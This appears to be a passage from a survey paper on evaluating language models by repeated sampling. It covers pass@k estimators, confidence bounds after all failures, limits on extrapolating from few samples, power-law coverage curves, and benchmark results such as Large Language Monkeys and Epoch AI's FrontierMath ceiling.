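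The same example fits a distinction that Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, take from educational testing. In a cognitive diagnostic model, a student who has all the skills for a question still gets it wrong with some "slip" probability, and a student who lacks a skill still gets it right with some "guess" probability. A success rate of 0.1% could mean that a language model lacks a skill and guesses right 0.1% of the time, or that it has all the skills and slips 99.9% of the time. Such a high slip probability would be strange in a student, but it roughly describes a language model that can do every step and nearly always goes wrong somewhere. An evaluator cannot tell the two cases apart from the score alone, which is why Jo and Wilson argue that evaluators should state their theory of capability before they interpret a score.

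*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026, hereafter *Exploring the Hidden Cost*) distinguishes ability from reliability. In one of its examples, a model attempts each of ten tasks four times. It solves nine of them at least once, but none on all four attempts. The paper describes the model as able to do all nine, though none reliably. In this usage, one success in four attempts is enough for "can", whereas Harding and Sharadin treat reliability as part of the ability.

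Voudouris and colleagues would replace the single cut-off with a curve showing how the probability of success changes with difficulty. For arithmetic, an evaluator would vary the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying. The interpretation of a 0.1% success rate on ten-step problems would then depend on whether the model solves 90% of nine-step problems or also fails at two steps. The evaluator has to define difficulty in advance, without looking at which problems the model fails. Voudouris and colleagues concede that nobody yet has a mature theory of what makes problems hard for language models. A yes-or-no answer also requires a cut-off somewhere on the curve.

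For some harms, a single success may matter. Harding and Sharadin remark that people may be concerned if there is any situation in which a model produces hate speech, so the threshold for reliability depends on the capability. A service that received a million requests for hate speech a day and complied with probability 0.001 would produce about a thousand pieces of it daily. Still, the threshold cannot be zero, or UNIFORM would have the capability too. This reasoning also bases a claim about what a model is able to do on what people worry about. One could instead keep the same threshold for every ability and say that some outputs matter even when they are too rare to show that the model has the ability. Hate speech can also do harm as soon as someone reads it, while an attacker with 999 broken programs and one that works has to find the working one.

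### Running the same model again

A person who throws a thousand darts gets tired or improves along the way, but an evaluator can reset a language model to exactly the same state before every sample. The share of successes therefore approaches the model's probability of success, p, as the samples accumulate. Philosophers had to stipulate a success rate of one in a thousand for Susie, the haphazard darts player, but they could measure a model's rate. Measuring p does not settle whether 0.1% is enough for an ability, but it removes one source of disagreement, since everyone can accept the same value.

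Unlike a lucky throw, a lucky run of a model can also be repeated at will. Sunehag (2026) points out in *From Grind to Grasp* that the random numbers in a run come from a seed, a starting value for the software that generates them. Fixing the seed, the prompt and the numerical operations fixes the output, so anyone who records the seed of a successful run can repeat the success.

This causes a problem for Harding and Sharadin, who include the random seed among the background conditions. If any set of conditions is allowed, an evaluator can choose a seed that produces a correct solution, and the model then solves the problem every time. Requiring the same seed to work across many queries would prevent this for broad abilities, but not for writing one particular program. The definition works better if the seed varies, as in Sunehag's treatment of reliability, which is based on how much work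 a system needs to reach a required success probability over random seeds.

Sunehag also limits how much information a system receives, because hints can replace work. In one of his examples, a program searches for a hidden string of zeros and ones, and each digit it receives in advance halves the search. Choosing a seed also provides information. For the model with p = 0.001, picking out a successful seed takes about 10 bits. Picking out a seed with which UNIFORM writes the 100-token solution takes about 1,661 bits, exactly as many as spelling out the solution, so whoever chooses that seed has in effect written the program. With the p = 0.001 model, the choice of seed provides only about 10 of those bits, and the model provides the rest.

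### The model or the model with its verifier

In repeated sampling, the verifier supplies those 10 bits by picking the correct sample out of a thousand. They count as the system's own work if the verifier is considered part of the system, and as outside help if it isn't. Sunehag says that when people claim a model "knows" something, they sometimes mean its weights alone and sometimes the whole workflow that drafts, checks and selects answers. In either case, knowing how to solve a task means being able to solve it within a given budget of work. Sunehag calls success that takes a great deal of work "grind" and the ability to succeed with less work "grasp". A workflow that needs a thousand drafts and a thousand checks can solve the problem, but not within the budget of a single draft.

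Under Harding and Sharadin's rule, a feature belongs to the model to the extent that evaluators hold it fixed in every evaluation. Sampling settings vary between evaluations, and verifiers vary between tasks, so both would be background conditions. But if a verifier that selects outputs is only a background condition, UNIFORM counts as able to prove any provable theorem, because with a perfect proof checker and enough draws it would eventually produce a proof. The selected output would even respond to the problem as an attempt should, but only because the checker would accept a different proof if the theorem changed.

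One solution is to apply the test for trying to each sample. Another is to treat the model and the software around it as a new system, which Harding and Sharadin allow when that software is complex enough. Under the second approach, pass@1 describes the model with its sampler, and pass@1000 describes a larger system that includes a verifier.

In a system that combines repeated sampling with a verifier, the verifier both marks each sample right or wrong and selects the one to use. Wang and colleagues include the verifier in their definition of success probability, but only to mark samples. A user can usually do without the selection when the success probability p is 0.9, but not when it is 0.001. An answer key can select answers only to problems that someone has already solved, while unit tests and proof checkers can also select answers to new problems.

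Voudouris and colleagues hold that no choice of subject is universally correct, and that any choice is acceptable if evaluators say which one they mean. A glass in a protective box is still fragile, even if the glass and box together are not. Harding and Sharadin similarly argue that when a content filter blocks every harmful output, the model keeps its general ability but lacks it in that deployment. To judge a deployed model, they would hold fixed whatever the user cannot change. They expect only the prompt to vary for a commercial chatbot, but a user can often request another answer too, and so partly controls the number of samples.

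The ability may also belong to the user. Harding and Sharadin note that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model even if the model cannot create it alone. Voudouris and colleagues add that in a trial where people attempt a dangerous task with a model's help, the result may depend more on the people than on the model, and that it is then unclear whose ability the trial has measured.

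## What a finite number of samples can establish

Every evaluation draws a finite number of samples, n, for each problem and counts the successes, c. How much we can learn about pass@k from these counts depends mostly on whether k is smaller or larger than n.

### Estimating pass@k when k is at most n

Suppose a model solves a problem in 2 of 10 samples, and the evaluator wants its pass@5. The obvious method is to put the observed rate, 0.2, into the formula in place of p, which gives 1 − 0.8^5 = 0.672. Chen and colleagues used a different estimator in the Codex paper:

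pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. In the example, there are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five of the ten samples. A group of five contains no success only if all five come from the eight failures, and there are C(8, 5) = 56 such groups. The other 196 groups contain at least one success, so the estimate is 196/252, or 0.778.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over many evaluations equals the true pass@k. Each group of five is a set of five independent samples, so the chance that it contains a success is exactly pass@5. The groups overlap, so their results are correlated, but correlation does not change the expected value of an average.

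The obvious method amounts to drawing five times from the ten recorded samples and putting each one back, so it can count the same failure several times. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that reusing a recorded sample is not the same as drawing a new one. They are discussing pass^k, the chance that all k samples succeed. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) prove in *Few Trials, Many Metrics* that this method's estimate of pass@k is too low on average.

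If p is 0.2, the true pass@5 is 0.672. An evaluator who sees two successes would get a closer estimate from the obvious method, but other evaluators would see none, one, or four. Averaged over all of them, the obvious method gives 0.594 and the unbiased estimator gives 0.672.

A single unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. In this example, its standard deviation is 0.29. At k = 10 there is only one group of ten samples, so the estimate is 1 if the model succeeded at all and 0 if it didn't. Averaging over many problems reduces the noise, but evaluators who want a usable pass@k for a small benchmark need n well above k.

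Kazdan and colleagues note that the estimator is undefined when k exceeds n. With n = 10 and k = 11, for example, there is no group of 11 samples to count. No other formula based on c can give an unbiased estimate in this case, because its expected value is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while pass@k is a polynomial of degree k. The two cannot agree for every p when k is larger than n.

### When every sample fails

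If a model fails on all n samples, the pass@k estimate is zero for every k up to n. The estimated standard error is also zero, because the usual calculation substitutes the observed success rate for the true rate p. Milletarì and Kundu warn that these zeros do not show that p is zero.

A more useful approach is to ask which values of p would make such a run of failures surprising. All n samples fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

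(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 straight failures, the upper bound on p is 2.95%, because a model with a higher p would fail 100 times in a row less than 5% of the time.

Putting this bound into the formula for pass@k gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(k/n). When k = n, the bound is 95%, so 100 failures in a row do not rule out a pass@100 of 94%. They rule out almost no value of pass@1000, because the bound is then 1 − 0.05^10, which is within a trillionth of 100%. A model with p = 0.001 would probably solve the problem in a thousand samples, but its first hundred samples would all fail about nine times out of ten.

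To show with 95% confidence that pass@k is below 5%, the evaluator needs 0.05^(k/n) to be greater than 0.95. Taking logarithms gives

n > k × ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4k.

For k = 100, that means 5,841 failures without a single success. Showing the weaker claim that pass@k is below 50% takes far fewer failures, about 4.3 × k. The table gives the 95% upper bounds for one problem.

| Straight failures (n) | p | pass@100 | pass@1000 |
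|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% | 95% |
| 5,841 | 0.051% | 5% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 3% | 26% |
| 58,404 | 0.005% | 0.5% | 5% |

These bounds do not give the probability that p is small. To calculate that, an evaluator needs a prior, a distribution that describes how likely each value of p was before the first sample. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes how to update the prior for a single question with the observed successes and failures, then calculate error bars for pass@k from the updated distribution.

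After a run of failures, the estimated chance that further samples will succeed can depend almost entirely on the prior. Let p be the probability that a single sample succeeds. If every p between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand, then after n failures the chance that at least one of the next k samples succeeds is k/(n + k + 1). For 100 failures and 1,000 further samples, that is 91%. If the evaluator instead starts with a 50% probability that p is exactly zero and spreads the rest evenly between 0 and 1, the chance is 0.9%.

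Even with 10,000 samples per problem, estimates of pass@k may depend on the success rate assigned to problems the model never solved. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, analyze public data in which a model failed 87 of 140 programming problems on all 10,000 samples. If the success rate on those 87 problems is set to zero, the model's chance of failing all k = 1000 attempts at a problem, averaged over the 140 problems, is 71.3%. A common correction, which adds half a success and half a failure to each problem's count, lowers this to 67.8%.

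### Why more problems do not replace more samples

Singh and Singh prove that if an evaluator draws only n samples per problem and k is larger than n, testing more problems generally does not make up for the missing samples. They assume that the problems are drawn at random from a large population in which p varies between problems. The evaluator records what share of the problems had no successes, one success, and so on up to n. Adding problems makes these shares more precise, but populations with different pass@k can produce exactly the same shares.

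Dragoi and colleagues imagine two models, one that solves every problem with probability p = 0.5 and one that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. In the simplest case, with one sample per problem (n = 1), the models could not be told apart, even with a million more problems, although their pass@k differs at every larger k. A second sample per problem separates them, because the first model solves many problems exactly once in two tries and the second never does.

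The general argument uses moments. The first moment of the distribution of p is the average of p over the problems, the second is the average of p², and so on. The chance of getting c successes in n samples is a polynomial in p of degree n, so the recorded shares depend only on the first n moments. They also determine those moments exactly. The average chance of failing all k samples can be written in terms of moments too. For k = 2, it is

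average of (1 − p)² = 1 − 2 × (average of p) + (average of p²).

For any k, the expression contains every moment up to the k-th. The shares determine the moments only up to the n-th, so they determine pass@k when k is at most n. Singh and Singh show that for every larger k, two populations can have identical shares but different pass@k.

One of their constructions compares a population in which p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a population in which p takes only a few values. For n = 3, two values are enough: p = 0.211 on half of the problems and p = 0.789 on the other half. In both populations, the problems split equally among zero, one, two and three successes in three samples. At k = 10, however, the model fails on 9.1% of the problems in the first population and 4.7% in the second. At k = 100, the figures are about 1% and 2 in 100 billion. The first population includes problems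 with p close to zero, so its failure rate falls slowly, as 1/(k + 1). In the second, no problem has p below 0.211, so the failure rate falls exponentially.

Singh and Singh build the two populations for n = 64, and these again give identical shares and eventually diverge in the same way. The divergence can start well beyond n. For the even spread, the failure rate at k = 1000 is 0.100%, and any population with the same shares at n = 64 must fail at a rate between 0.091% and 0.111% at that k.

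The ambiguity remains even if we assume that difficulty varies smoothly. For n = 64, two smooth distributions can produce the same shares even though problems with a very small p are five times as common in one as in the other. As k grows, the ratio between their failure rates approaches five.

### How large the gap is on real benchmarks

Singh and Singh measured the ambiguity with the public data mentioned above, which contain 10,000 marked samples per problem from two of Meta's Llama 3 models. They used competition mathematics problems from MATH, school word problems from GSM8K and programming problems from CodeContests, with 127 to 140 problems in each set. They treated each problem's observed success rate as its true p and calculated the shares that an unlimited number of such problems would produce at n = 16. They then found the lowest and highest failure rates at k = 1000 consistent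 with those shares, and did the same for n = 64.

| Benchmark and model | Failure at k = 1000 | Range from n = 16 | Highest ÷ lowest | Range from n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 183 | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, 70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 2,612 | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K, 70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 2.2 | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, 70B | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 1.5 | 71.3% |

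The uncertainty is larger on MATH when expressed as a ratio, but larger on CodeContests in percentage points. On MATH, the larger model's failure rate is uncertain by a factor of over 2,600, but its pass@1000 is between 92% and almost 100%. On CodeContests, the factor is only 1.5, but pass@1000 could be anywhere from 22% to 50%. The wide range on CodeContests matters more to a developer who wants to know how many problems the model can solve with enough tries. A large ratio like the one on MATH matters more to someone concerned with how often a dangerous request fails a thousand times in a row.

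With 64 samples per problem, the ranges become narrow in all four cases. On GSM8K, the entire failure rate at k = 1000 comes from one problem, which the model solved in 13 of 10,000 attempts. It solved every other problem more than 20% of the time, so the shares are enough to isolate the hard one.

Problems with p between about 1/k and 1/n cause trouble because the model usually fails them at n samples and often solves them at k. Singh and Singh recommend the share of failure from this band only as a warning sign, because it does not determine the range's width. They built an artificial benchmark of 128 problems, kept the nine hard ones fixed and varied the success probabilities of the 119 easy ones. This left failure at k = 1000 unchanged but altered the relative width of the range by a factor of 28 at n = 16 and more than 10^16 at n = 64. The easy problems matter because the evaluator sees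 one set of shares for the whole population and has to work out from it which counts came from hard problems.

### Exceptions and assumptions

For some populations, the first n moments do determine the whole distribution of p. If p = 0.5 on every problem, two samples per problem are enough to show that the variance of p is zero. Every problem must then have the same p, so the evaluator knows pass@k for every k. The same is true of the model that always succeeds on half of the problems and never on the rest, since its moments are possible only if p is always 0 or 1. Both cases require an unlimited number of problems, because a finite set of counts only approximates the moments.

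The theorem also concerns pooled counts from a population of problems. If an evaluator cares only about a fixed list of problems and keeps each count attached to its problem, each problem's p is identifiable in principle, because it determines how that problem's count is distributed. In practice, the evaluator sees only one count per problem, and 16 straight failures are compatible with any p up to 17%.

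Singh and Singh's model assumes that samples are independent given p, that every problem gets the same number of samples, and that nothing else about the evaluation changes. Changing the length limit or the program that extracts the answer changes p itself. The theorem does not directly cover data collected by giving extra samples to the problems a model keeps failing. Singh and Singh accept that this extra sampling can help, but argue that it cannot determine pass@k at large k without further assumptions.

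The ranges in the table leave out the noise from testing a limited number of problems. To include it, Singh and Singh derive a cruder 95% interval from the share of problems with no successes. In simulated evaluations of the smaller model on MATH, with 128 problems and 16 samples each, the typical interval for the failure rate at k = 1000 ran from almost zero to 42%. With an unlimited number of problems, the upper end was 16.8%.

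The same reasoning gives a more useful result when every sample on every problem fails. The one-sided version of the interval then implies that the population's average pass@k is at most 1 − 0.05^(k/S), where S is the total number of samples and k is at least n. The 58k rule therefore applies to the total. For k = 100, an evaluator could test 100 randomly drawn problems 59 times each, and 5,900 failures would show that the average pass@100 is below 5%. But 59 failures on any one of those problems are compatible with a pass@100 above 99% on that problem, so a low average does little to rule out that a model might solve a particular problem.

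Taking more samples per task does not make up for having too few tasks either. Milletarì and Kundu simulated an evaluation with 20 tasks and 20 samples per task, in which the average success rate was 48%. Treating the 400 results as independent evidence about tasks in general gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The correct figure was 7.3, because the evaluation included only 20 tasks. More samples would have improved the estimates for those tasks without reducing the uncertainty about others.

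### Bayesian estimates from few samples

Some researchers respond to noisy pass@k scores by estimating something else. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, a paper presented at the 2026 ICLR conference, propose a score called Bayes@N. It estimates a model's average success probability, which is pass@1, and adds an interval that describes the remaining uncertainty. In its basic form, it starts from a uniform prior and estimates the success probability on each problem as (c + 1)/(n + 2). Averaging over the problems gives

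Bayes@N = (n × average accuracy + 1)/(n + 2).

The score rises whenever average accuracy rises, so it always ranks models in the same order as accuracy. Its advantage is that its interval also works for small samples and does not shrink to zero width when a model fails every time.

Hariri and colleagues tested 20 models on four mathematics contests of 30 problems each, with 80 samples per problem. For eleven of the models, they measured how many samples a ranking needed before it matched the final one and stopped changing. On one contest, Bayes@N needed 44 samples on average, while the best of pass@2, pass@4 and pass@8 needed about 70. On another, the averages were 27 and 49. When models shared a rank unless their scores clearly differed, the 20 models filled only 11 to 14 ranks, depending on the contest.

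The comparison favors Bayes@N by design, because the "final" ranking was by average accuracy after 80 samples. It shows that accuracy at small n predicts accuracy at large n better than pass@k does. Which of two models is better can depend on k, so someone who will draw eight samples and check them all needs the ranking by pass@8. Hariri and colleagues' warning about noise applies to any of these measures, though. In a simulation with 30 problems, they compared two models with true average success probabilities of 60.8% and 62.1%. Even with 80 samples per problem, the models were ranked correctly only 84% of the time, and reaching 95% took about 200.

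In *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues keep pass@k as the target. They fit a prior to the results on all the problems instead of choosing one in advance. If most problems on a benchmark are either easy or nearly impossible, a problem with no successes is probably nearly impossible, so its estimated p falls. Bowyer and colleagues likewise recommend a hierarchical model for a whole dataset, since a separate prior for each question doesn't capture how the questions are related.

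Verine and colleagues tested the approach on three sets of programming problems, including HumanEval. Giving the prior an explicit share of problems with p = 0 was especially informative where many problems had success probabilities at or near zero. They also propose a diagnostic, ΔPass, for judging whether further sampling is likely to help, and caution that its interpretation depends on the fitted prior.

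Tironi and colleagues compared a similar fitted prior with direct estimates, using data with 80 samples per problem. The unbiased estimator was more accurate in every comparison where k was no larger than the number of samples used, n, although the reference values came from the same estimator applied to all 80 samples. For larger k, the fitted prior was more accurate than putting the observed success rate into the formula. With 10 samples per problem, it reduced the typical error in the average of pass@1 to pass@60 from 5.1 to 2.9 percentage points. They therefore recommend the unbiased estimator up to k = n and the fitted prior beyond it.

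Even with this help, their 95% intervals for pass@60 were about 25 percentage points wide on average when the evaluation used five samples on each of 30 contest problems. The intervals contained the reference value for all 20 models tested, but they are valid only if the fitted prior has roughly the right shape. Singh and Singh's theorem implies that this shape cannot be fully checked from the counts alone. Forecasts from power laws or beta distributions need a similar assumption. In Singh and Singh's GSM8K example, a fitted beta distribution underestimated the failure rate at k = 1000 by a factor of more than 85.

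## Repeated-sampling experiments and attempts to extrapolate them

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 samples per problem to find out how many more problems a language model solves with thousands of tries instead of one. They reported their results as coverage, another name for pass@k. Singh and Singh later analyzed these samples.

### Up to 10,000 samples per problem

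Brown and colleagues tested two of Meta's Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on 128 problems from GSM8K, 128 from MATH, 140 from CodeContests and 130 from MiniF2F-MATH. A solution to a MiniF2F-MATH problem is a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Each sample was drawn independently, with no access to earlier attempts. On the fifth benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, models fix reported issues in real software projects, and one sample is a whole session of searching and editing code. The researchers ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open coding model, 250 times on each of the 300 issues. They also tested smaller and older models on MATH and CodeContests.

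| Model | Benchmark | Coverage at a smaller budget | Coverage at a larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% (k = 1) | 56% (k = 250) |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | MATH | 82.9% (k = 100) | 98.4% (k = 10,000) |
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | MATH | 0.27% (k = 1) | 57% (k = 10,000) |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | CodeContests | 0.02% (k = 1) | 7.1% (k = 10,000) |
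| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | CodeContests | 28.7% (k = 1,000) | 37.9% (k = 10,000) |

The last row follows from Singh and Singh's counts for the same samples. Coverage was still climbing there when the budget ran out.

The open model solved 56% of the SWE-bench Lite issues with 250 attempts per issue, while the best single-attempt system at the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43%. The comparison is uneven because a developer would need the project's tests to know which of the 250 attempts to use.

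Taking a few samples from a cheaper model also solved more issues, at a lower total cost, than taking one sample from a more expensive model. With the same software tools, five DeepSeek attempts per issue solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total. One attempt per issue solved 24.0% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the same amount of computation, the smaller Llama model had higher coverage than the larger one on GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F-MATH, but the larger one almost always did better on CodeContests.

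Within a family of models, the curves of coverage against the logarithm of k had similar shapes but were shifted sideways, so a weaker model needed roughly a fixed multiple of the stronger model's samples to make the same gain in coverage. On these benchmarks, at least, much of the difference between a small model and its larger relative was in how many samples each needed.

### Problems that no sample solved

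All eight Pythia models, an older open family with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, scored zero on CodeContests after 10,000 samples per problem. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code. Even the larger Llama failed to solve 87 CodeContests problems, and the DeepSeek model failed to fix 44% of the SWE-bench Lite issues in 250 attempts each. On MATH, the smaller Llama solved all but two of the 128 problems.

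Some of these failures may be verifier errors. CodeContests includes solutions labeled correct, and Brown and colleagues ran them through the tests. For 35 of the 122 problems with such solutions in Python, at least one solution failed. Some problems allow several correct outputs but the tests accept only one, so a correct solution can still fail. On SWE-bench Lite, 34 issues had tests that could give different results for the same code. The researchers ran these tests 11 times and took the majority result. Excluding these issues left the trend much the same.

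On GSM8K, the larger Llama failed only one problem on all 10,000 samples, and the answer key for that problem was wrong. In the problem, a man bets on three horse races, losing $5, winning $11 and losing $16.50, for an average loss of $3.50 per race. The key gives $3 because whoever wrote it put the third loss at $15. The smaller Llama answered $3 at least three times, so under the coverage measure the weaker model could solve a problem that the stronger one could not.

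### How exponential curves add up to a power law

Brown and colleagues found that for most models and tasks, coverage approximately followed the curve

coverage ≈ exp(−u × k^(−v)),

where u and v are positive numbers fitted to the data. When coverage is close to 100%, the failure rate (1 − coverage) is then about u × k^(−v). This is a power law, in which every tenfold increase in k divides the failure rate by the same factor. The fit was poor in some cases, including the smaller Llama on MiniF2F-MATH.

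A single problem's failure rate falls much faster, because (1 − p)^k is exponential in k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) and *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) explain the slower fall of the average by the spread of p across problems. Easy problems soon add almost nothing to the average failure rate, and the remaining failures come from problems with ever smaller p. If enough problems have p close to zero, the average keeps falling slowly as k grows.

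A beta distribution allows an exact calculation. This is a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1, with two parameters, a and b. Its density is

f(p) = p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1) / B(a, b),

where B(a, b) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The smaller a is, the more problems have p near zero. To get the average failure rate at k, multiply the density by (1 − p)^k and integrate over p. The multiplication only changes the exponent of (1 − p) from b − 1 to b + k − 1, so the integral is another constant of the same kind:

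average failure at k = B(a, b + k) / B(a, b).

For large k, this ratio is approximately proportional to k^(−a), so the average follows a power law even though each individual problem follows an exponential.

For example, with a = 0.5 and b = 1, the model solves a third of the problems on the first try, and the later failure rates are as follows.

| k | Average failure | Share of problems with p below 1/k | Failure on one problem with p = 0.01 |
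|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 100% | 99% |
| 100 | 8.8% | 10% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.89% | 1% | practically zero |

The second and third columns nearly agree for large k because the problems still unsolved after k samples are mostly those with p below about 1/k. The exponent of the power law therefore describes how quickly the share of problems with p below a given threshold shrinks as that threshold approaches 0.

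Schaeffer and colleagues prove that this does not depend on the beta distribution. The average failure rate follows a power law with exponent v if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(v−1), and, under mild conditions, only if it is. The rest of the distribution can have any shape. If every problem has p above some minimum, the average failure rate eventually falls exponentially. They found an example in counts of how often models answered 159 requests that they are trained to refuse. For most models, the average failure rate followed a power law, but one small Llama model answered every request at least once within the sampling budget. It therefore had no very small values of p, and its average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

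Levi fitted the beta formula to Brown and colleagues' curves and found an exponent of about 0.35. (Levi writes p for the chance of failure, so the two parameters swap roles.) At that exponent, halving the remaining failures takes about seven times as many samples. Levi's formula also includes a maximum coverage, which may be below 100%, to allow for problems the model never solves.

A different formula in the same paper fits the curves about as well. It assumes that all problems are equally hard but that attempts are correlated, so that k attempts are equivalent to only 1 + 2^(−κ) + 3^(−κ) + … + k^(−κ) independent ones. At κ = 0.5, 10,000 attempts are equivalent to about 199. The cause of an average curve therefore can't be determined from its shape alone. In this case, other evidence favors differences in difficulty over correlation, since Brown and colleagues drew their samples independently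 and the success rates plainly differed between problems. Schaeffer and colleagues also plotted the curve for each problem and found exponential decline, but this is weak confirmation. An estimate of pass@k for one problem depends only on its number of successes, and its curve has nearly this shape whatever that number is.

A finite benchmark cannot follow a power law indefinitely. Among 128 problems, one has the smallest nonzero p, the probability that a single sample solves the problem. Once k is well beyond the inverse of that p, the failure rate falls exponentially toward the share of problems with p = 0. A power law can therefore fit the measured range very well and still be wrong when extrapolated to a k a hundred times larger.

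### Forecasting coverage from a small sample

A developer who can draw only 100 samples per problem may want to estimate pass@1000. The usual approach is log-log regression, which fits a straight line to the measured part of the pass@k curve on logarithmic scales and extends it. Kazdan and colleagues object that this treats the points on the curve as separate evidence, even though they all come from the same samples. If a problem has both successes and failures, its estimate at one k determines its estimates at every other k.

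It also treats them as equally precise. For a problem with p = 0.01 and 100 samples, the paper's formulas give a standard error of 1 percentage point for pass@1 and 48 points for pass@100.

The data may not follow a power law at all, or may do so only at values of k beyond the budget. For example, suppose the true failure rate is 0.9/k + 0.01/k^0.25. For k up to 10, the first term accounts for almost all of the failure rate. A power law fitted to the values at k = 1 and k = 10 gives a failure rate of 0.011% at k = 10,000, but the true rate is 0.11% because the second term is much larger than the first at that point.

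Kazdan and colleagues propose this procedure instead:

1. Spend the budget one sample at a time. Each sample goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far. If several are tied, it goes to the one with the fewest attempts.
2. Assume that p follows a beta distribution across problems, and find the a and b that make the observed counts most probable. The chance of s successes in n attempts is then C(n, s) × B(a + s, b + n − s) / B(a, b), which statisticians call the beta-binomial distribution.
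3. Put the fitted a and b into the formula for average failure at k, and subtract the result from 1.

The second step works directly with counts, so it does not treat a problem with no successes in 20 attempts as having p = 0. It also allows a different number of attempts for each problem, which the regression does not.

Under the rule in the first step, a problem that the model has solved once gets no more samples until the model has solved all the others. This makes sense for large k because the model will almost certainly succeed within 1,000 tries whether p is 0.25 or 0.75, so there is no point in measuring the difference. For a simpler estimator, Kazdan and colleagues derive the ideal number of samples per problem, which is proportional to the square root of p × (1 − p)^(2k−1). This number is largest at p = 1/(2k), or 0.0005 for k = 1000. A problem with p = 0.01 should get about 1/3,000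 as many samples as a problem with p = 0.0005. An evaluator does not know p in advance, so the rule only approximates this allocation.

Kazdan and colleagues tested their method on Brown and colleagues' samples and a set of refusal counts, both with 10,000 attempts per item. They predicted pass@k for k between 10 and 1,000 from an average of one to 100 attempts per item, then compared the predictions with the values from the full data. Their method came closest across models and datasets. The fit used by Schaeffer and colleagues consistently underestimated pass@k at large k because it put too many problems near p = 0. For some models, the new method's mean squared error was less than a tenth of the others', so its typical error was less than about a third as large.

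The regression did worst and often predicted pass rates above 100%, which the researchers capped at 100% before calculating the errors. As they write it, the regression makes the logarithm of pass@k a straight line in the logarithm of k, and a rising line has no upper limit. Brown and colleagues' original curve never exceeds 100%, so the impossible predictions are not evidence against it.

The paper shows the errors on real benchmarks as heat maps and gives exact numbers for a simulation. It had 64 problems, with p drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and a total budget of 256 samples for predicting pass@1000. Taking square roots of the mean squared errors gives the typical errors, in percentage points:

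| Method | Same number of samples per problem | More samples for hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-binomial fit | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Schaeffer and colleagues' fit | 17 | 5 |

The test behind these numbers favored the beta-binomial fit. An even spread between 0 and 1 is a beta distribution with a = b = 1, so the method's main assumption was exactly true. Pass@1000 also averages 99.9% in such a population, so a fit of roughly the right shape was unlikely to be far off.

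On real benchmarks, p may not follow a beta distribution. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that even with unlimited data, their method would only find the beta distribution closest to the true distribution of p, which may still give the wrong pass@k. Besides the large underestimate on GSM8K, Singh and Singh found that a fitted beta distribution overestimated failure at k = 1000 in their other three cases, with forecasts 4.5% to 29% above the upper end of the plausible range. Kazdan and colleagues also point out that developers with very many users need forecasts for k far beyond 10,000, where nobody has measured the actual pass@k.

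### An estimated ceiling for the models of 2025

In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Epoch AI used repeated runs to estimate how much of FrontierMath the best models of the time could solve with any number of tries. FrontierMath is a hard benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems, and the estimate covered 290 of them, ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level. Most answers are large integers or complicated expressions, so a model has almost no chance of guessing one.

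The research organization ran OpenAI's GPT-5 on the whole set 32 times. It also had 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that could search the web as well. The gains are in percentage points.

| Runs | GPT-5 | Gain from doubling | ChatGPT Agent | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | | 27% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 | 34% | 6.9 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 | 40% | 5.9 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 | 45% | 4.8 |
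| 16 | 45% | 2.1 | 49% | 4.0 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 | | |

Here, each doubling of k added about one point less than the previous doubling. If coverage grew in proportion to the logarithm of k, as it nearly did for some of the models Brown and colleagues tested, every doubling would add the same amount. If the gains keep shrinking at this rate, GPT-5 would gain another 0.5 points and then nothing, so Epoch AI put GPT-5's ceiling below 50%. ChatGPT Agent would gain about 6 more points.

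Adding runs of other models brought the total to 127. Together, these runs solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. Epoch AI added 7 points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, cautiously assuming that the two would solve different additional problems, which brought the figure to 64%. It had no good curve to extend for the remaining models, so it assumed that they had as much left to gain as ChatGPT Agent, which raised the ceiling to 70%. After allowing for errors in 10% of the problems, it concluded that about 20% of the benchmark was probably out of reach.

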